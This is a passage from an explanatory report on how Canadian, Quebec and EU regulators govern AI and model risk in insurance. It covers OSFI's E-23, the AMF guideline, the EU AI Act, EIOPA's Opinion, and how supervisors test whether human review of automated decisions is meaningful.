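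OSFI's guideline also covers generative AI, which the American bank regulators left out of their guidance. Firms asked whether they could exclude low-risk uses, such as summarising documents with ChatGPT, from the requirements for critical models. OSFI replied that they could decide based on how they use the model. An insurer could therefore give a language model a low risk rating for drafting marketing emails and a high one for summarising a claimant's medical records.

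Firms also complained that the definition was too broad, but OSFI kept it broad on purpose. This should add little work for trivial models, because only models with more than negligible risk must go into the inventory and through the full set of controls.

### A home insurance price, from proposal to retirement

Suppose an insurer wants a machine learning model to set renewal premiums for 200,000 homes without an underwriter. The average premium is $1,500. The model will use each home's age, past claims and postal code, as well as an outside vendor's software that assesses the roof from aerial photographs.

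Under E-23, the model's owner (the person or unit responsible for it) starts by writing down what the model is for and how the insurer will use the prices it produces. Because the model uses AI, the owner should also consider how explainable it needs to be, whether it could produce biased results or threaten privacy, and whether it needs extra controls.

The insurer then enters the model in its inventory with a provisional risk rating. The entry names the owner, developer, reviewer and approver, and lists the data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. OSFI's minimum list does not include the staff who use the model or anyone who checks its individual results.

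To set the rating, the insurer considers quantitative factors, such as the size and growth of the portfolio, and qualitative ones, such as the model's complexity or level of autonomy, the reliability of its data and its impact on customers. This model would probably rate high, since it prices every home the insurer covers and no underwriter is involved. A high rating means more frequent and thorough reviews, fuller documentation, more senior approval and closer monitoring.

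The postal code needs particular care because, as OSFI and FCAC warn in their 2024 report, apparently harmless data of this kind can stand in for race or religion. To test for this accurately, the insurer would have to collect data on its customers' race or religion, which creates a privacy risk. The two agencies call this a dilemma and do not resolve it.

People who did not develop the model must then validate it. They may be employees or an outside firm. For this model, they should also examine the vendor's photo software. They send their findings and a recommendation to the approver.

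The approver may accept a model with known weaknesses if other measures compensate for them, or if the "model stakeholder group" justifies using it anyway. The second option is lenient because OSFI's definition of stakeholders includes the model's developers and users, who may be the most eager to launch it.

Before launch, the insurer tests the model in its live systems and writes procedures for handling exceptions. It also makes sure explanations of the model's results reach the right staff, who in this case would include those answering calls from customers whose premiums have risen.

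After launch, the insurer monitors the model against thresholds it set in advance. For example, the vendor's software might start to mistake solar panels for roof damage after an update, causing 3,000 homeowners to each pay $400 too much. The error would add $1.2 million to premium income of $300 million, or 0.4%. The insurer would not notice it if it investigates only when total premiums differ from the expected figure by 5%.

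OSFI also expects institutions to track software updates from outside suppliers and to review a model after significant changes in its data. Either step might reveal the problem. If neither does, the insurer may first hear of it from angry customers. An underwriter who opened one of the 3,000 files would probably see the solar panels within seconds.

When the insurer retires the model, it should warn the staff who depend on it, keep it for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, and watch for after-effects.

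### What E-23 expects of people

A "model reviewer" in E-23 assesses the model, not customers' cases. OSFI does not ask for a person to look at any individual price, refusal or claim. Several passages deal with related subjects, but an insurer could comply with each of them without reviewing individual cases.

OSFI says that "black box" or autonomous models may need alternative controls, but does not specify any. These could include an underwriter's approval or an automatic limit on price rises. Suppose the insurer sends every increase above 30% to an underwriter, and 2% of renewals rise by more than that. Underwriters would check 4,000 homes, but probably few homes with solar panels, because adding $400 to a $1,500 premium raises it by about 27%.

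OSFI also wants institutions to have processes for handling "autonomous decision making" when they monitor AI. This could mean that a person approves certain decisions, or only that an alarm sounds when the average price jumps.

Explainability requirements may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the applicable regulations and its potential impact on customers. A good explanation would help an underwriter judge whether a price makes sense, but the guideline does not require the insurer to explain the price to the homeowner.

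The guideline mentions overrides once, giving "excessive overrides" as an example of a performance problem that could justify retiring a model. As in SR 11-7, the reasoning is that frequent overrides by staff suggest a faulty model. But OSFI does not say how many overrides are excessive, or tell institutions to record the reasons for them or check how they turned out. It also does not treat a very low number as a warning. In the home insurance example, nobody can override the price, so excessive overrides could never reveal a faulty model.

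OSFI's risk rating measures a model's inherent risk, meaning the risk before any controls. If an underwriter who confirms the model's prices counts as a control, adding one does not lower the rating, and the insurer must review and monitor the model as closely as before. This is stricter than the NAIC bulletin for American insurers, under which human involvement in decisions can help justify weaker controls.

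But autonomy is a factor in inherent risk. The insurer could argue that a model is less autonomous if an underwriter must confirm its prices, even if the underwriter never rejects one. OSFI does not define autonomy, so a supervisor testing this argument would have to find out what the underwriter actually does.

### OSFI's other statements on human oversight

OSFI has written more directly about people in documents that carry less force. In the 2024 report, OSFI and FCAC wrote that institutions must clearly disclose when AI affects customers, and that explanations should suit the people who receive them, including customers. They also warned that poor communication between a model's developers and its users could lead staff to misuse it. But the agencies said the report's practices were not meant as guidance.

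In 2025, more than 170 people from banks, insurers, consumer groups, universities and government took part in the industry forum that OSFI co-sponsored. In the final report, which OSFI published on 23 March 2026, participants called for human oversight of material decisions only "where possible and appropriate". They also wanted institutions to define which actions of an AI agent need human approval, and to give consumers a timely way to seek redress when an AI decision seems unfair.

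OSFI made its clearest statement on human oversight in a bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which McCarthy Tétrault's *Managing the AI Risks in the Financial Sector* dates to 13 July 2026. The bulletin suggests that institutions treat AI output as an input to a decision, not as the final result. For "material or high-impact decisions", it recommends accountable human oversight and records that would let an auditor see how the AI's output affected the outcome.

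Such records would help to distinguish real review from a formality. A note that the underwriter compared the software's roof assessment with the photograph and found solar panels is evidence that someone checked, while the word "confirmed" alone doesn't show how the underwriter reached the decision.

For AI agents, OSFI recommends limiting autonomy, adding approval checkpoints for high-impact actions and granting only the access a task requires. For example, an agent that assesses roofs could read photographs but not send bills. OSFI also suggests manual fallbacks in case the AI fails, so an insurer would need to keep some staff who can price a home policy without it.

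The bulletin has two weaknesses for customers. OSFI says institutions "can consider" these measures, so an insurer that rejects them has not clearly failed to meet an expectation. OSFI also does not say whether a decision must be material to the insurer or to the customer, and an extra $400 that is trivial to an insurer may matter to a retired homeowner.

### Quebec's right to put your case to a person

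Quebec's privacy law gives customers more than E-23 does. Section 12.1 of Québec Official Publisher's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993) applies when a business uses personal information to make a decision "based exclusively on an automated processing". The section took effect on 22 September 2023, according to Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*.

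The business must tell the person that software made the decision no later than when it announces the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose the personal information it used, the reasons and main factors behind the decision, and the person's right to have that personal information corrected. It must let the person present observations to an employee "who is in a position to review the decision".

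A Quebec homeowner with solar panels could therefore find out that the price depended on a damaged roof, and send the insurer a photograph. The employee who receives it must be able to review the price, so a call centre worker who can only read from a script would not be enough. But section 12.1 does not expressly require the employee to reconsider the price or to reply by a deadline. The insurer must keep the information it used for at least a year after the decision, so it should still exist if the homeowner complains a few months later.

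Unlike the GDPR, this law does not require a business to qualify for an exception before automating a decision. The right in section 12.1 also isn't limited to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it may cover modest price rises that Article 22 of the GDPR would not.

As in Europe, much depends on whether review by a token human exempts a decision from the rule. Gouvernement du Québec's *Décision fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé de renseignements personnels*, which covers a parallel rule for public bodies, defines a decision as exclusively automated if no human intervention has a real effect on it. If the same test applies to businesses, an insurer whose underwriter approves every price without looking would still be subject to section 12.1.

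Quebec's privacy regulator, CAI (2026), doubts that giving individuals control over their information protects them well enough, because organisations have much more power than individuals. The solar panel example supports this view, because the insurer might correct the price only for homeowners who send photographs, unless an employee notices the mistake recurring. CAI recommends requiring an algorithmic impact analysis for AI systems that make automated decisions about people. The analysis would add to the existing privacy assessment and could find some faults before any customer has to complain.

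### The AMF's guideline on AI

Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), has also written a guideline on AI. It consulted on a draft from July to November 2025, and its chief executive signed the final version on 30 March 2026. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027, the same day as E-23. BLG's *Québec’s AMF lays out its expectations for the use of AI* (2026) calls it the first AI guideline from a provincial financial regulator.

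The guideline, printed in the AMF's *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026), applies to insurers authorised in Quebec and to deposit-taking institutions, among others. Much of it resembles E-23, including the inventory, risk ratings and controls for each stage of a system's life. The AMF also wants one senior manager to be accountable for all of an institution's AI systems. For each system, the institution should list the factors that would be discriminatory to use, including stand-ins such as a postal code.

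The AMF says an institution should restrict its use of an AI system that has a high risk rating if it lacks some of the information it needs to assess the system. The AMF mentions case review, in which a person analyses the results, only as an example of a restriction, so an insurer could choose a different one. The passage would not apply to an insurer that has complete information about a high-risk system.

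Some summaries make the AMF's guideline sound stricter than it is. *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions* (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, 2026) gives human review as an example of a measure for high-risk systems but leaves out the condition about missing information. The Chambre de l'assurance, whose members include Quebec's brokers, agents and claims adjusters, goes further in *AI in Insurance* (2026), saying that the AMF now requires human oversight or authorisation when AI recommends or influences a decision such as refusing to insure someone. The guideline contains no such general requirement.

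The Chambre's interpretation could still affect practice. The Chambre tells its members that they must be able to intervene at any time and use their own judgment instead of simply following the software. An adjuster who takes this seriously has a professional reason to question the software's recommendation, even if the employer would prefer a quick answer.

The AMF's most useful additions for customers are about communication. An institution should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and let them ask for a person, who should step in within a reasonable time. It should also clearly and simply explain any decision that AI made or recommended to an employee. The privacy law's right to reasons covers only exclusively automated decisions, so an insurer could avoid it by giving an underwriter a real part in the decision, but the AMF would still expect an explanation.

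The table shows what each document offers a homeowner whose premium rises because of AI.

| Document | Explanation for the homeowner | Access to a person |
|---|---|---|
| OSFI's Guideline E-23 | None specified | None specified |
| OSFI's July 2026 bulletin | None specified | Suggests human oversight if the decision is material or high-impact |
| Quebec's privacy law | On request, if software alone decided | An employee able to review the price, if software alone decided |
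| AMF guideline | Yes, even if AI only recommended the price | On request, but not necessarily someone who can change the price |

### Principles or fixed rules

OSFI's *Backgrounder* on E-23 explains that a framework of principles can apply to models built with any technology. OSFI does not prohibit any modelling method, so institutions can try new ones. A small insurer can meet the guideline with simpler procedures than a large bank. The *Backgrounder* also says that model risk can affect consumer protection, although the guideline defines model risk as adverse financial impact.

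OSFI had good reason not to require human review of every result of every model. In the home insurance example, spending five minutes on each of the 200,000 renewals would take underwriters nearly 16,700 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs. Most of the prices would be unremarkable, and the underwriters would probably soon approve them without much thought.

This argument is weaker for refused claims, which are fewer than renewals and can do more harm. Without prescribing any technology, OSFI could have expected insurers to have a competent person review refusals. The guideline already includes customer impact in the risk rating, which counts against the reply OSFI might give, that its job is to keep institutions sound.

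Many firms also wanted more detail, even though it would have reduced their freedom. Some with hundreds of models asked how often to review them, and OSFI replied that the frequency should depend on each model's risk rating. Others asked how much a self-learning model, which changes constantly, can change before it needs new approval. OSFI let institutions set their own criteria. An insurer could set them so loosely that its model would never need approval again, and only a supervisor who examined the criteria would notice.

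The complaints about vendors are the most persuasive. Firms said that some vendors refuse to share enough documentation, but OSFI made no exception and expects each institution to get what it needs. Firms also asked for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after putting them into use. OSFI refused, though an institution may allow limited and specific uses before validation is complete.

That refusal protects customers in cases like the solar panel error, where the fault came with an update. But participants in OSFI's industry forum said even Canada's largest financial institutions may have little influence over the terms some suppliers offer. A small home insurer presumably has less, and may have to choose between a tool it cannot properly check and no tool. OSFI's position is still reasonable, because the insurer, not the homeowner, chose the supplier.

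The forum's participants also complained that financial regulation in Canada spans 14 jurisdictions, and that uncertainty about the rules may discourage investment in AI. A federally regulated insurer with customers in Quebec will have to follow both E-23 and the AMF's guideline from 1 May 2027. Because the two are similar, one inventory and one set of risk ratings could meet many of the requirements of both. The insurer would still need to provide explanations and access to a person for its Quebec customers, and might find it simpler to offer both in every province.

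## 2025 to 2026: which insurance decisions EU oversight duties reach

The AI Act's oversight duties depend on a list of uses. The only entry specific to insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention car insurance, home insurance or claims. In Canada, by contrast, insurers must apply E-23 to nearly all their models from May 2027, whatever kind of insurance they sell.

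Much of the industry's AI is therefore outside the entry. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) cites a 2024 report in which 50% of non-life insurers, which include car and home insurers, already used AI, compared with 24% of life insurers.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

The European Commission was due to explain by 2 February 2026 which systems are high-risk, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. It published a draft on 19 May. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission extended the consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have adopted one as of early December, so the details could still change.

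The guidelines will not bind anyone even then. The European Commission accepts in the general part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the authorities that enforce the Act will probably use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

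In its part on listed uses, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) defines "risk assessment" as evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or withdraw cover, or on what terms. It defines "pricing" as the methods and criteria for setting premiums. The Act's entry joins the two with "and", but the Commission considers either one enough to make a system high-risk. A tool that recommends excluding back problems from a health policy is therefore high-risk even if an actuary sets the premium without AI.

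The Commission interprets life and health insurance fairly broadly, including accident and sickness cover, private long-term care insurance, private health cover that supplements a public system, and credit life insurance, which pays off a loan if the borrower dies. AI that prices a homebuyer's life cover for a mortgage is therefore high-risk, while AI that prices the insurance on the house is not.

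| Use of AI | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to accept a life insurance applicant | Yes |
| Predicting a group's medical costs to set its members' premiums | Yes |
| Pricing credit life insurance for a borrower | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Designing a life insurance product, without assessing individuals | No |
| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid, or how much to pay | No |

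*EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) summarises the response of the Actuarial Association of Europe, which dislikes the dividing line and wants classification to follow the substance of the risk rather than the legal form of the product. That would treat similar risks alike, but it would make it harder for insurers to tell in advance which rules apply.

### Why claims fall outside, and where the line blurs

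According to the European Commission, claims software checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or calculates the payment, which is different from assessing a customer's risk or setting a price. The Commission acknowledges that the result might affect "the enjoyment of the health insurance".

That acknowledgement is awkward because the insurance entry is in a part of the list called "Access to and enjoyment of" essential services. The Commission's definition of risk assessment also includes decisions on whether to "deliver" insurance services and refers to effects on the performance of an insurance contract. An insurer performs its contract mainly by paying claims, so a claimant could use these passages to argue that claims software belongs on the list. The Commission's conclusion still fits the Act better, since lawmakers wrote "risk assessment and pricing" and the list is exhaustive.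 The Commission can add uses that meet the Act's conditions by delegated act, a form of secondary law.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which set out the oversight duties, therefore do not protect a patient whose insurer uses AI to refuse a claim for a knee operation. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if software alone made the decision.

The Commission's examples do not include prior authorisation. Software that checks whether a policy covers an operation seems closer to claims management than to risk assessment, even though the patient has not yet had the operation.

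A tool that searches a claimant's medical records for undisclosed illnesses is harder to classify. Using the result only to refuse the claim looks like claims management. But if the insurer uses it to cancel the policy, the tool may be assessing risk, because the Commission's definition includes withdrawing cover. The classification would depend on the purpose for which the provider designed and marketed the tool.

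The Act's entry on credit scoring exempts systems used to detect financial fraud, but its insurance entry does not. If a life insurer's underwriting tool also flags suspicious applications, the European Commission would treat the whole tool as high-risk. A fraud detector falls outside the insurance entry only if it is a separate system.

This might tempt providers to split a product into smaller ones. The Commission would therefore assess connected systems together if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. For example, if one AI agent scores an applicant's medical history, another proposes exclusions and a third calculates the premium, the three would count as one high-risk system, whatever the provider calls them.

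Insurers also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold. A model used only for this is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it is also used to price individuals' life insurance.

### A human reviewer does not change the classification

A life insurer's software stays high-risk even if an underwriter makes every final decision, because only the software's intended purpose counts. The European Commission adds that a provider cannot exempt a system from the rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

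The Actuarial Association of Europe wanted classification to depend on autonomy and human oversight, according to Hadjistyllis. This has some merit because a tool that refuses applicants by itself is more dangerous than one that an experienced underwriter often overrules. But it would reward insurers for adding reviewers who agree with everything. The Commission's approach removes that incentive, and Article 14 already takes autonomy into account in determining how much oversight a system needs.

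The association also wanted approval by the actuarial function, which EU law requires every insurer to have, to count as "meaningful human oversight". Actuaries are well placed to find faults in a pricing model, but their approval is closer to validation than to case review. If an approved model prices 40,000 health policies and gets 400 wrong, the approval does not help those 400 customers unless someone can set aside the price in a particular case, as Article 14 requires.

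### The exemption for minor tasks, and how profiling removes it

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk and perform one of four kinds of minor task. The European Commission interprets these categories narrowly, because the system must not materially influence the decision. The table applies the Commission's reasoning to life insurance.

| Permitted task | Might qualify | Probably would not |
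|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Flagging incomplete application forms | Labelling medical records "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving completed human work | Making an underwriter's letter clearer | Proposing a very different premium |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Reporting completed decisions that differ from earlier ones | Proposing a result for a new applicant |
| Preparing for an assessment | Finding the relevant page of the underwriting manual | Recommending whether to accept the applicant |

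Even a system that performs only a minor task does not qualify for the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, finances or behaviour. Sorting applicants by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, according to the Commission, but predicting someone's lifespan from their smoking habits and family history almost certainly is. AI that assesses an individual applicant's risk will therefore rarely qualify. The actuaries asked for practical guidance on how the exemption and the profiling rule apply together in individual pricing.

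The profiling rule also protects employees, which could make it harder to detect human reviews that are only a formality. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses AI to find inconsistent hiring decisions but loses the exemption because the software also evaluates the recruiters. A life insurer might also lose the exemption if it used AI to find underwriters who approve every recommendation and the software scored each underwriter. The insurer could analyse the decisions without evaluating individuals, but it would then be harder to tell who needed more time or training.

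If a system is exempt, neither its provider nor the insurer has the duties that apply to high-risk systems. The Commission encourages companies that buy AI to look for exempt systems in the EU's public register. An insurer should check the register before relying on a vendor's assurance, even though the authorities would penalise the vendor for deliberately misclassifying its system.

### When a pricing model may not count as AI

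Some pricing models may be outside the Act because they may not count as AI. The Commission's earlier guidelines on the definition of AI exclude certain systems that use established methods such as linear or logistic regression. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which gives the views of a working group, asks for confirmation that this also excludes generalised linear models, which insurers commonly use to set prices.

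In 2026 the association asked the Commission to give the same confirmation and extend it to mortality tables, according to Hadjistyllis. The request is understandable, because actuaries have used these methods for decades and can explain how they work, but a familiar formula doesn't help a person who can't afford the health policy it prices. The draft's examples treat AI that reviews life insurance applications as high-risk even when it relies on mortality tables, which suggests that any such exclusion would have a limit.

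### Extra duties for life and health insurers

Article 27 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires life and health insurers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it for underwriting or pricing. Lenders that use AI to score individuals' credit have the same duty. Most other private companies have it only if they provide public services.

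The insurer must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system is likely to affect and what harm it could cause them. It must also describe how people will oversee the system and what the insurer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. If it has already assessed some of these points under data protection law, it can build on that work.

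Article 27 should make it harder for insurers to be vague about human oversight. An insurer that tells customers "our experts remain in control" would have to tell an authority what those experts do. But the article sets no minimum level of oversight. An insurer could truthfully report that two underwriters monitor 100,000 automated decisions a year, and the authority would have to judge whether that is enough.

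Under Article 86, a person affected by an insurer's decision can ask the insurer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the insurer based the decision on a listed system's output, the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies whether or not software decided alone, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. A life insurer therefore cannot avoid explaining a refusal by having an underwriter confirm it. But Article 86 does not give the applicant a right to a new decision. If the Commission is right that claims software is not on the Act's list of high-risk systems, the article does not entitle someone whose health insurance claim is refused to an explanation.

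Insurers can meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following existing governance rules, mainly those in Solvency II, the EU law on insurers' finances and governance. Solvency II requires effective internal controls and effective governance in proportion to the nature, scale and complexity of the business. These standards are broad, and supervisors will have to decide how they apply to a model that refuses applicants.

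### EIOPA's Opinion on the remaining uses

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published on 6 August 2025, is the main guidance for AI that the Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. It covers claims, fraud detection, and car and home pricing, and applies to brokers and other intermediaries as well as insurers. A health insurer will therefore have to follow the AI Act for its underwriting software and consult the Opinion for its claims software.

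EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors and stated that it creates no new requirements. The Opinion explains how to apply existing laws, including Solvency II and the Insurance Distribution Directive, which requires firms that sell insurance to treat customers honestly and fairly. These laws cover mathematical models whether or not they count as AI, so a car insurer gains little under them by arguing that its pricing model is a regression rather than AI.

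#### How much control each system needs

EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the impact of each AI system and then choose controls to match. The insurer should consider how many customers the system affects, how vulnerable they are, how sensitive the data is and how far the system acts by itself. It should also consider whether the law makes the insurance compulsory, and how a failure would affect the insurer's finances, operations and reputation.

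Suppose a small car insurer's software refuses 300 claims a year without human involvement. The number is low, but drivers must have liability insurance and each refusal could cost someone a lot of money. In its reply to EIOPA's draft, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) used a similar case to ask whether the insurer's size or the effect on customers should matter more. The final Opinion gives weight to both, but EIOPA emphasises the impact of the particular system, so a small insurer could not rely on its size alone.

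EIOPA's expectations are "very limited" for systems with little impact. An insurer could try to justify lighter controls by having a claims handler confirm each refusal, as it could under the American state regulators' bulletin.

#### What EIOPA expects of people

Most of the Opinion's passage on human oversight covers who is responsible for what within the company. The board is responsible for the overall use of AI and must know enough about it to understand the risks. Compliance staff and auditors check that the company follows the law, the data protection officer checks how the AI uses personal data, and actuaries control the systems within their area. The insurer may also appoint an AI officer or committee.

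EIOPA wants staff to be trained well enough to oversee AI effectively, and expects them to help find and reduce bias. The passage does not mention overrides, the review of refused claims or reviewers' workload. A car insurer could have a well-informed board, a diligent auditor and an AI committee, and still let software refuse claims without anyone reading them.

EIOPA accepts that insurers may have no suitable alternative to hard-to-explain AI systems for processing images, video or text, and suggests that more human oversight could compensate for the lack of explanation. This works if the reviewer can check the original material. For example, a claims handler who sees that software has valued a dented door at €200 can look at the photograph and a repair bill. But if the software gives only an unexplained fraud score, the handler may have nothing to compare it with, and adding a second handler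 would not help.

EIOPA says customers should be able to ask how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them, and get an answer in simple language. This resembles the right to an explanation in Article 86 but also covers claims and car insurance. It has less legal force, because EIOPA is telling supervisors what to expect of insurers, not giving customers a new right. Customers should also be able to complain, although EIOPA thinks insurers' existing complaints procedures will normally be enough.

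An annex suggests records that insurers could keep for higher-risk uses, such as why they chose an algorithm, what data they trained it on and how they measure its performance. The examples do not include overrides or the evidence a reviewer considered, so the records would help someone reconstruct the model but not check whether a claims handler had read the file.

EIOPA also considered writing detailed guidance for particular uses. In its impact assessment, it concedes that broad principles may leave some systems without appropriate controls, but notes that detailed guidance could be costly for insurers and take longer to produce. The principles at least cover every use immediately. Refused claims would be a good subject for detailed guidance, since they are common and can do serious harm.

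### What insurers and actuaries objected to

Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025) argues that people need only oversee the system as a whole, because checking every run would prevent automation. The federation, which represents national associations of insurers, would let software oversee low-risk uses and reserve human intervention for "material decisions or anomalies".

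The disagreement about claims is therefore smaller than it seems. Refusing to pay for a €30,000 operation is surely a material decision, so Insurance Europe's test seems to call for human involvement in that case. It is harder to say whether refusing a €90 dental bill is material, and to whom. The final Opinion neither adopts the federation's wording nor requires review of individual cases, so an insurer can still choose to oversee only the system.

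The federation complained more broadly that EIOPA was creating obligations while claiming to explain existing ones, partly by writing "should" so often. The criticism is fair because an insurer that ignores a supervisor's expectation may have to justify itself even if no law mentions AI. EIOPA kept "should" in most of the text, but wrote that insurers "could" keep the records it suggested.

Insurance Europe also objected to EIOPA's request for data "free of bias", because some bias becomes apparent only after a model has produced results. In the final text, EIOPA asks for "reasonable efforts" to remove bias. The federation had less success in asking that executives, rather than the board, set and communicate AI policy. EIOPA left this with the "administrative, management or supervisory body".

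Insurance Europe wants insurers to be able to withhold details of fraud models, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. But an honest claimant whom the model has wrongly flagged needs some explanation to be able to respond. The federation accepts that a refused claimant might need an explanation of why the decision was fair. An insurer could perhaps tell the claimant that two invoices have the same number without revealing how much that added to the fraud score.

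The working group of the Actuarial Association of Europe was more favourable, apart from its request about traditional models. It called EIOPA's suggestions for dealing with outside suppliers pragmatic and welcomed the recognition that some measures of fairness conflict with the actuarial principle that people with equal risks should pay equal premiums.

BETTER FINANCE, a federation that represents investors and users of financial services, pressed for insurers to remain liable to customers for any damage from AI, including AI they bought from someone else. EIOPA's final text makes insurers "ultimately responsible" for the systems they use, but does not discuss compensation. The federation also described employees as the "front line" of risk management and supported training for them.

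EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors apply the Opinion two years after its publication, which would be August 2027. It may also write further guidance on particular AI systems, and generative AI could be one place to start. In EIOPA's February 2026 survey of the technology, 36% of the uses insurers reported were customer-facing, and 23% of all insurers surveyed planned to start using it within three years, according to DLA Piper.

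## 2025 to 2026: how supervisors test whether a human review was real

Data protection authorities have had to be more specific than EIOPA about human review, because the GDPR's limits on automated decisions depend on whether a person really took part. Since 2025, three of these authorities and Spain's AI agency have published practical advice on what a real review involves.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) was the first of the four. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (March 2025), consists largely of questions that an organisation can ask about its own process. The final version followed on 23 July. It covers manageable workloads, real authority to override and the monitoring of override rates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

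The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why oversight fails, and its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns that analysis into a list of checks. In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) wrote a guide to Article 14 of the AI Act.

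None of this advice binds an insurer by itself. AESIA describes its guide as non-binding, and the EDPS does not supervise insurers. But the Dutch and British authorities enforce data protection law against insurers, so their criteria are a good indication of what their investigators would ask. The ICO has reason to think that many organisations would struggle to answer, because the impact assessment for its draft refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently (ICO, 2026).

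### Did the reviewer have the file, and time to read it?

The ICO expects a reviewer to take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The Dutch authority also asks whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, or can get it. If they can't consider anything else, the decision may still count as automated. One of its examples is a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. A claims handler would need access to the garage's invoice, not just a fraud warning, to see that the repair cost €1,250.00 rather than €125,000.

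To check what a reviewer read, an examiner could use an access log of the documents the reviewer opened before deciding. The reviewer's note also helps if it mentions something that was in the file but not in the software's summary. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the action the person finally took. Comparing the two shows whether the reviewer changed the result, but not what the reviewer read.

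The Dutch authority says no single review time suits every decision. It suggests asking how many cases reviewers assess each day and whether they have a daily minimum, then going through the process with them several times to see how long it takes. The EDPS suggests limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during reviews.

An examiner can use the staff roster and the time stamps on decisions to estimate how long reviewers spend on each case. If eight reviewers work seven hours each and confirm a total of 1,200 refusals, they have an average of 2.8 minutes per refusal. The examiner should then look at how the times vary. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on a missing form and 15 minutes on a disputed diagnosis are probably reading the files. If every refusal takes 2.8 minutes, they may just be keeping pace with a target. Time stamps can overstate review time because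 a file may stay open while the reviewer is doing something else.

### Did the reviewer have the skill?

The ICO wants reviewers to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. The Dutch authority goes further by asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. It also asks whether they know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, and cites an Austrian court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to accept an algorithm's results uncritically.

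Blind test results would be better evidence of reviewers' skill than the usual certificates and attendance lists, which show only that someone took a course. The EDPS recommends periodically testing reviewers' decisions without the system's support. An insurer could give its nurses 50 old claims with the software's recommendation removed and compare their answers with those of a panel of specialists. A nurse who disagrees with the panel on 20 of the 50 is unlikely to catch many of the software's mistakes, however long she has for each file.

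One person may not have all the necessary skills. A surgeon can judge whether a patient needs an operation without knowing why a model gives so much weight to the patient's age. The Dutch authority suggests a team in such cases, made up of subject specialists and people who understand the algorithm. The examiner would then need to know who was on the team and whether the surgeon could reach the algorithm specialist when a recommendation looked strange.

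### Could the reviewer change the result without a penalty?

A company can give reviewers the authority to override a system without ensuring that they can exercise it. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager sees that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct it in the system. The EDPS therefore wants reviewers to have a job description that explicitly mentions overriding and an easily accessible override button. It also wants them to be able to halt the whole system if they suspect a general fault.

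Companies often have few records to show that a human review was real. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, Sharma describes helping about a dozen companies prepare for the AI Act. When he asked for evidence of human oversight, they tended to produce an organisational chart. He would look instead for a named reviewer, the limits of that person's authority, the events that should trigger an intervention and the route for escalating a problem. An examiner could also ask a reviewer to reverse a dummy refusal and check whether the payment goes through.

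The ICO says that the reviewer must also act before the organisation applies the decision to the person. If an insurer's system emails refusals at noon and reviewers open the files at two o'clock, the time stamps alone would show that the review came too late.

Even a reviewer with full authority to change a decision may be afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could change the result but rarely did. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. According to the Dutch authority, a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff that the ministry would check any corrections and make them explain themselves.

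Pressure can also come from commercial targets. In an example from the Dutch authority, a company that assesses claims for insurers tells its staff not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. If such a rule was written down, an examiner would find it in bonus schemes, performance reviews and disciplinary records, like those UnitedHealth must disclose. If it wasn't, the examiner could compare the careers of the reviewers who override most and least often, and interview both groups in confidence.

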